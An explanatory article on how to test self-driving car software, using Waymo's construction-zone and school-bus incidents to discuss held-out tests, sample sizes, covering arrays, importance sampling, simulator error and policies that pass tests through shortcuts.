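On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Sataua, the ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones and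 emergency vehicles, and Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The comparison behind the 82 per cent figure leaves out freeways, so it is not evidence of how safely the cars drive on them.

A closure matters morally because it keeps traffic away from people working in the road. The published accounts don't establish why the cars drove in, and at least three explanations are possible.

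- *Perception.* The sensors or the software that interprets them may have missed the cones or signs. The recall notice promises an update to "detect when the vehicle is in" a construction zone, which supports this explanation, but it also promises to make the car avoid entering one, which may involve the policy.
- *A shortcut.* The software may recognise closures by a particular arrangement of cones or signs that this one lacked. PlanT 2.0's reliance on cones was a weakness of this kind.
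- *Memory of the road.* The lane is open on most days, and the policy may have given its map or earlier recordings more weight than what the sensors detected.

Waymo could investigate these cases with its own records. If the car's list of detected objects has no cones, perception failed. If the list includes the cones, engineers can replay the approach in a simulator, first with the cones rearranged and then with the map showing the lane as closed, to see which change keeps the car out of the lane.

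Cars with the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake in the same place, while human drivers make different mistakes. If three of these cars enter the same closure, they put road workers at risk three times, but a tester learns little more about the software than from one entry.

The November closure was a held-out test of the changes Waymo made after May, assuming its engineers had not used that closure in development. The department said the cars had continued to enter active construction zones despite those changes. The changes therefore didn't work at every new closure, whatever the cause of the failures.

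The incident with the Highway Patrol is harder to interpret because overtaking slow vehicles on a freeway is usually fine. The car may have failed to recognise the police vehicles, or it may have recognised them without responding to the fact that they were blocking the road on purpose.

### Turning an incident into a test

Engineers can rebuild an incident in a simulator from the car's recordings. They first run the software version that failed. If it behaves well in the simulator, the reconstruction has left out something that mattered. They then vary the scene, for example by moving the bus or changing the light, and run the repaired version on all the variations. The simulated road users have to react to the car, because the repaired version will soon take it to positions the original car never reached.

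Crashes between human drivers can also be used as tests. Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. Such crashes are useful because in some of them a factor that rarely matters decided the outcome. But replacing the driver who started the conflict is an easy test if that driver was drunk or speeding, since any car that drives normally would avoid the crash.

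An incident is no longer held out once engineers have used it to repair the policy. Waymo designed its November 2025 update around the bus encounters it had found, so passing those encounters shows only that the repair works on them. They remain useful as *regression tests*, which check that an old fault hasn't returned. To get new evidence, testers need scenes that share the factor but differ in ways the engineers haven't seen, such as a bus stopped beyond a bend or one whose arm stays out for several minutes. The original incident can still serve as a held-out test of another company's software if that company's developers haven't trained on it, but they are more likely to have done so once the details are public.

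If Waymo gave an examiner the faulty August 2025 release, the examiner could also use it to check a proposed set of school bus scenarios. If that release passed, the scenarios would be too weak to use for approving its successor.

A library built from incidents also misses the kinds that people rarely notice. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, which is why so many of these violations came to light. Hardly anyone records a car that passes a child too fast if the child stays on the kerb. Such a library would have very few of these kerb scenes, despite having plenty with school buses, so testers have to write the kerb scenes themselves.

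## What would a sufficient test look like, and how large would it be?

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car leaves more room when passing a child standing beside the road than when passing an adult. Crash records can't confirm this, because failing to leave the extra room would rarely cause a crash. A reasonable test takes about 5,800 simulated drives for each version of the software, plus some drives on a test track. Deciding what the simulated drives should contain is harder than running them, which costs little.

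### A protocol for one claim

1. *Fix the claim.* Before any drives, the tester writes down that the car must leave at least 20 cm more room for the child (δ), that an irrelevant change may alter the room by at most 5 cm (ε), and that nobody may get less than a stated minimum. The claim covers only roads where the opposite lane is empty, so the extra room endangers no one. Fixing the numbers first rules out a pass mark chosen to suit the results.
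2. *List the features.* Light, weather, speed limit, road width, the person's distance from the kerb and whatever stands beside her should vary between scenes. Coat colour, skin tone and rucksacks should make no difference. This list limits which shortcuts the later steps can expose.
3. *Seal the scenes.* An independent keeper receives the frozen software and builds scenes from combinations missing from its development. Memorised scenes can then no longer explain a pass.
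4. *Run pairs.* Swapping the adult for the child in the same scene rules out the street as the explanation. Changing the coat or the rucksack tests for those shortcuts, and a second run with an exact list of road users separates perception faults from policy faults.
5. *Sample at random.* The tester draws scenes in proportion to how often they occur on real streets and counts the failures, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for a pass.
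6. *Search for failures.* An adversarial search looks for listed features that shrink the child's extra room. If it finds none, it is less likely that the policy works only in the combinations the tester happened to choose.
7. *Repeat after each update.* Otherwise the result may describe software that is no longer in the car.

BSI publishes a standard that similarly requires a test case to specify, among other things, its objectives, inputs, steps, platforms and expected results. The expected result here should include an upper limit on how much room the car leaves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts excessively wide margins as a fault, because they slow traffic and unexpectedly cautious driving can lead to rear-end crashes.

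### How many pairs without a failure?

If a policy fails in a share *p* of scenes, the chance that it passes *n* scenes drawn independently at random is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a policy that fails in 1 per cent of scenes, the tester needs 0.99^*n* to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 pairs. Conversely, *n* pairs without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of

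1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a policy with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of such a clean result. It is not the probability that this policy's failure rate is below the bound.

The same formula gives a much larger number when the failure is a fatal crash. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that showing a rate below 7.1 fatal crashes per billion miles takes about 844 million miles without one, including a safety factor of two. That is three times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The test of roadside room is small because every pass produces a measurement, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

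A test that allows no failures will reject some good cars. A policy that fails in one scene in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of passing 299 pairs, so the test would reject about one such car in four. If the tester allows one failure, the same 1 per cent bound takes 473 pairs, and the good car's chance of passing rises to 92 per cent. The tester has to choose between these rules before the test starts. A bound of 0.1 per cent with no failures would take 2,995 pairs.

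Published tests of driving systems are often smaller. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan team tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe on 14 driving skills in simulation, running each case three times. The system passed six of the 14. It never collided in 50 cases with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at a crosswalk, but it collided 79 per cent of the time in 33 cases away from a crosswalk. The system may slow only at crosswalks, but other differences between the two sets of cases could also explain the results. A paired test would keep the person's path and the car's speed the same and remove only the crosswalk.

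If the 50 crosswalk cases had been a random sample, passing all of them would put an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate. Liu and colleagues instead base their confidence level on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They assume this holds over a smaller range for riskier cases, so they place more tests where the risk is high. They treat a skill as certified once the passed cases and the similar cases around them cover enough of the possible range.

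That assumption is reasonable for a policy whose behaviour changes smoothly, but doubtful for a planner like PlanT 2.0, whose planned speed jumped after a small rotation of the car. A tester who relies on it should test some cases that lie between the ones the policy has passed.

### Covering the combinations

Each of the six varying features can take three levels, such as day, dusk and night for light, which gives 3⁶ = 729 settings. Testing every setting to the 1 per cent standard would require 729 × 299, or about 218,000, pairs. At one minute per drive and two drives per pair, 100 computers would finish in three days. This is feasible, but adding four more three-level features would multiply the work by 81, and the same computers would need eight months.

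A much smaller design can include every *pair* of levels, such as night together with a parked van. There are 15 ways to choose two features and nine combinations of levels for each, which gives 135 pairs of levels. Eighteen settings can include each pair exactly twice. A design in which every pair appears equally often is an *orthogonal array*. A *covering array* requires only that each pair appear at least once (Grömping, 2025, *Generalizing a Sherwood (2008) construction for mixed level covering arrays*). Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) found in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* that the smallest covering array for six features at three levels has 12 settings.

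These designs need so few settings because they leave out most larger combinations. Suppose the policy gives a child extra room except when it is night, it is raining and she is standing beside a van. A test can reveal this only if one of its settings combines all three conditions. The six features have 540 such triples of levels, and each setting contains 20 of them. Eighteen settings therefore cover at most 360 triples and miss at least a third, while twelve settings miss more than half.

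How much this matters depends on how many factors a typical failure involves. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that nearly all failures involve at most six. In one web server, single values caused roughly 40 per cent of failures and pairs of values caused another 30 per cent, according to LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*. Testing every pair could have exposed about 70 per cent of the failures. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. Here, six-way coverage would require testing all 729 settings, but Colbourn and colleagues give a design that covers every four-way combination in 111.

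Those figures come from conventional software, and neural networks may fail differently. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs, using 400 combinations of changes to the photograph, the spelling or layout of the question, or both. Of the questions that two Qwen models passed under each change alone, 26 to 29 per cent failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed. With 25 tests per question, pairwise covering arrays found only 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions.

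Running the tests in an order based on other models' failures found about 80 per cent of the failures with the same number of tests. A keeper who has already tested several cars could likewise start each new test with the combinations that earlier cars failed. The models in these results were not driving models, so the percentages won't carry over, but the results are a good reason to test combinations of more than two factors.

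Testing only the hardest conditions isn't enough either. Most research on driving tests concentrates on critical scenarios, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). But 11 to 14 per cent of the Qwen questions that passed all 25 combinations of the strongest changes failed under milder changes. This is partly because the milder changes were separate random alterations, not weaker copies of the strong ones. A driving test has the same problem if the van is parked in slightly different places in the dusk and night scenes.

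The four-way design would include the child beside the van on a wet night at least three times, once for each level of any fourth feature. If the policy failed in half of such scenes, independently each time, the design would miss the fault at most one time in eight. Within each setting, the tester should draw the exact speeds and positions at random, so that the night scenes aren't all the same. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes this two-stage approach as an existing way to generate driving scenarios.

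### Several claims and related runs

The figure of 299 pairs is for a single claim. If a tester checks ten claims at 95 per cent confidence each, and the policy has a 1 per cent failure rate on each, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the tests will miss at least one fault, assuming they are independent. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, the tester needs 99.5 per cent confidence on each claim, which takes 528 pairs per claim. Testing a separate claim for each of the 729 settings would take 954 pairs per setting, or about 695,000 in all.

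Updates have the same effect. A policy whose failure rate stays at 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing each new set of 299 pairs. Over twelve monthly releases, the chance that at least one release passes is 46 per cent. Testing each release on 546 new pairs would keep that chance below 5 per cent. The tester can't reduce the number of pairs by pooling results from successive versions unless there is good evidence that the update left this part of the car's behaviour unchanged.

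The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the tester runs 300 pairs by making ten variations on each of 30 streets. If all the variations on a street pass or fail together, there are only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1. For partial correlation, a common approximation divides the number of runs by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of runs per street and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 pairs are worth about 55, and the bound is about 5 per cent.

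Wan and Wang handled related tests by keeping all versions of a photograph together when they estimated uncertainty. That doesn't help a tester who has seen no failures, because *ρ* can't be estimated from results that don't vary. It is safest to use a different street for each of the 299 pairs. Three repeats of one scene make its measurement steadier, but they count as one test.

### Random scenes and chosen scenes

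A bound of 3/*n* applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the scenes. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define a car's failure rate per scenario as an average over everything it will meet in service, weighted by how often each scenario occurs. If the scenarios fall into separate kinds, the overall rate is

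*θ* = Σ *wᵢθᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the share of encounters of kind *i* and *θᵢ* is the failure rate within that kind. Covering every kind therefore doesn't give the overall rate unless the tester also knows the shares.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a child beside a van on a wet night, and the policy fails in all of these encounters but no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, so it has a 74 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 random pairs, even though it never gives a child in that position extra room. An adversarial search that found this combination could make the policy fail on every run.

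A search that finds no failures doesn't give a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. After 2,000 runs without a failure, the tester can't report a failure rate below 3/2,000, because the search program chose each scene based on earlier results and may have spent most of its runs on one type of street.

Testers can favour difficult scenes and still estimate the overall failure rate if they choose the scenes with known probabilities. This method, *importance sampling*, weights each result by the scene's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose children at night make up 1 per cent of real encounters but half of the 300 test pairs. Each failure among these 150 pairs has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 15 of them fail and no other pairs do, the estimated overall failure rate is 15 × 0.02/300, or 0.1 per cent.

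Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe in simulated traffic where other vehicles behaved dangerously more often than normal. After weighting the results to reflect normal traffic, they estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They also found previously unknown faults, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

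Zhao and colleagues show that neither random sampling nor testing each kind of scene equally often is always better at finding a fault. In their simplest model, with *k* kinds of scene and a fault in one of them, equal testing works better when that kind makes up much less than 1/*k* of real encounters, and random sampling works better when it makes up much more. People whom cars seldom meet, such as wheelchair users, therefore benefit when their share of the tests is larger than their share of real encounters. If a change such as a new school made a rare kind of encounter common on some streets, the old bound would no longer apply there.

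### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can hide a failure that the real car would have, or produce one that it wouldn't. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and how safe the outcome is. The review concludes that testers should judge a simulator against each claim separately.

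Human drivers in the Michigan simulation crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in state records. Some of this agreement is built in, because the team's method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes match real statistics. Even a perfect match would not show that the simulator renders a child at dusk realistically enough to test whether a car detects her.

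Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of a statistical check on a simulator. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulations (2.25 per cent). The tester wants 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by at most two percentage points, but these results give only 83 per cent confidence, so the simulator fails. More simulations would reduce the sampling error but not any bias in the simulator. When failures are rare, passing the check would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a small road sample would probably contain no failures. Equal rates could also come from different kinds of failure.

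For the claim about roadside room, the tester can repeat some simulated pairs on a track with adult and child dummies. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the share of scenes in which the simulated car passes and the real one fails. If 20 randomly chosen track pairs all confirm the simulator's passes, the upper bound on that share is still 14 per cent. Adding the 1 per cent bound from the simulated pairs gives an upper bound of 15 per cent on the real failure rate, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. Even a million simulations would barely lower that total, because they can reduce only the 1 per cent.

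Bringing *s* below 1 per cent would take 299 track pairs, which would be enough to test the claim on the track without a simulator. The case for relying on simulation must therefore rest partly on other evidence, such as measurements showing that simulated cameras and brakes behave like real ones. The track has limits too, since the tester can't easily arrange fog there or reproduce a random sample of streets.

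### The size of the whole test

Testing one claim takes the following number of drives, with three runs of each version of a scene. The allowances for the search and the track are a matter of judgement.

| Part of the test | Content | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 299 scenes, each with an adult and a child | 1,794 |
| Four-way coverage | 111 settings, each with an adult, a child and a child in another coat, using sensors and then an exact list | 1,998 |
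| Adversarial search | As many scenes as the allowance permits | 2,000 |
| Test track | 20 scenes, each with an adult and a child dummy | 120 |

The 5,792 simulated drives would take one computer four days at a minute each. Testing ten claims would take more than ten times as many drives, because each claim would need a higher level of confidence. The main costs are likely to be the track, new sealed scenes for every release, and the people who check reported failures.

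### Four imaginary policies

Four different policies could all do well on the manufacturer's own scenes. The first has memorised those scenes. The second leaves more room for anyone with a rucksack, which only children carry in the development material. The third tracks the difference between children and adults. The fourth leaves more room for anyone standing with their feet together. In both the development material and the tester's set of figures and dummies, every child happens to stand that way and every adult stands with feet apart.

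The table gives the extra room in centimetres, except in the row that counts failures. In the random sample, nine in ten children have a rucksack and no adults do.

| Test and pass mark | Memorises | Rucksack shortcut | Tracks | Stance shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's scenes, at least 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Sealed scenes, only the child has a rucksack, at least 20 | 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
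| Sealed scenes, no rucksacks, at least 20 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| The same scenes with an exact list, at least 20 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Adult with a rucksack compared with the same adult without, at most 5 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest result in the search, at least 20 | −4 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Failures in 299 random pairs, none allowed | 281 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Track dummies without rucksacks, at least 20 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
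| *Not in the test:* child with her feet apart | 3 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The memorising policy fails on the sealed scenes, and the second policy fails when the rucksack is removed. The tracking policy passes every test, but this doesn't show that it reasons about children.

The stance policy also passes everything. The exact list doesn't expose it because the list includes each person's outline, which is narrower when their feet are together. The search doesn't expose it because the search isn't allowed to vary stance. On a real street, this policy would give a child standing with her feet apart no more room than an adult.

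Running 299,000 pairs with the same figures would not reveal the fault. Using figures from several suppliers or recordings of real children might, because their stances would vary even if nobody had thought of stance as a possible cue. Once someone notices the problem, the tester can add stance to the list and catch this policy in the next round, but the list could still omit some other cue.
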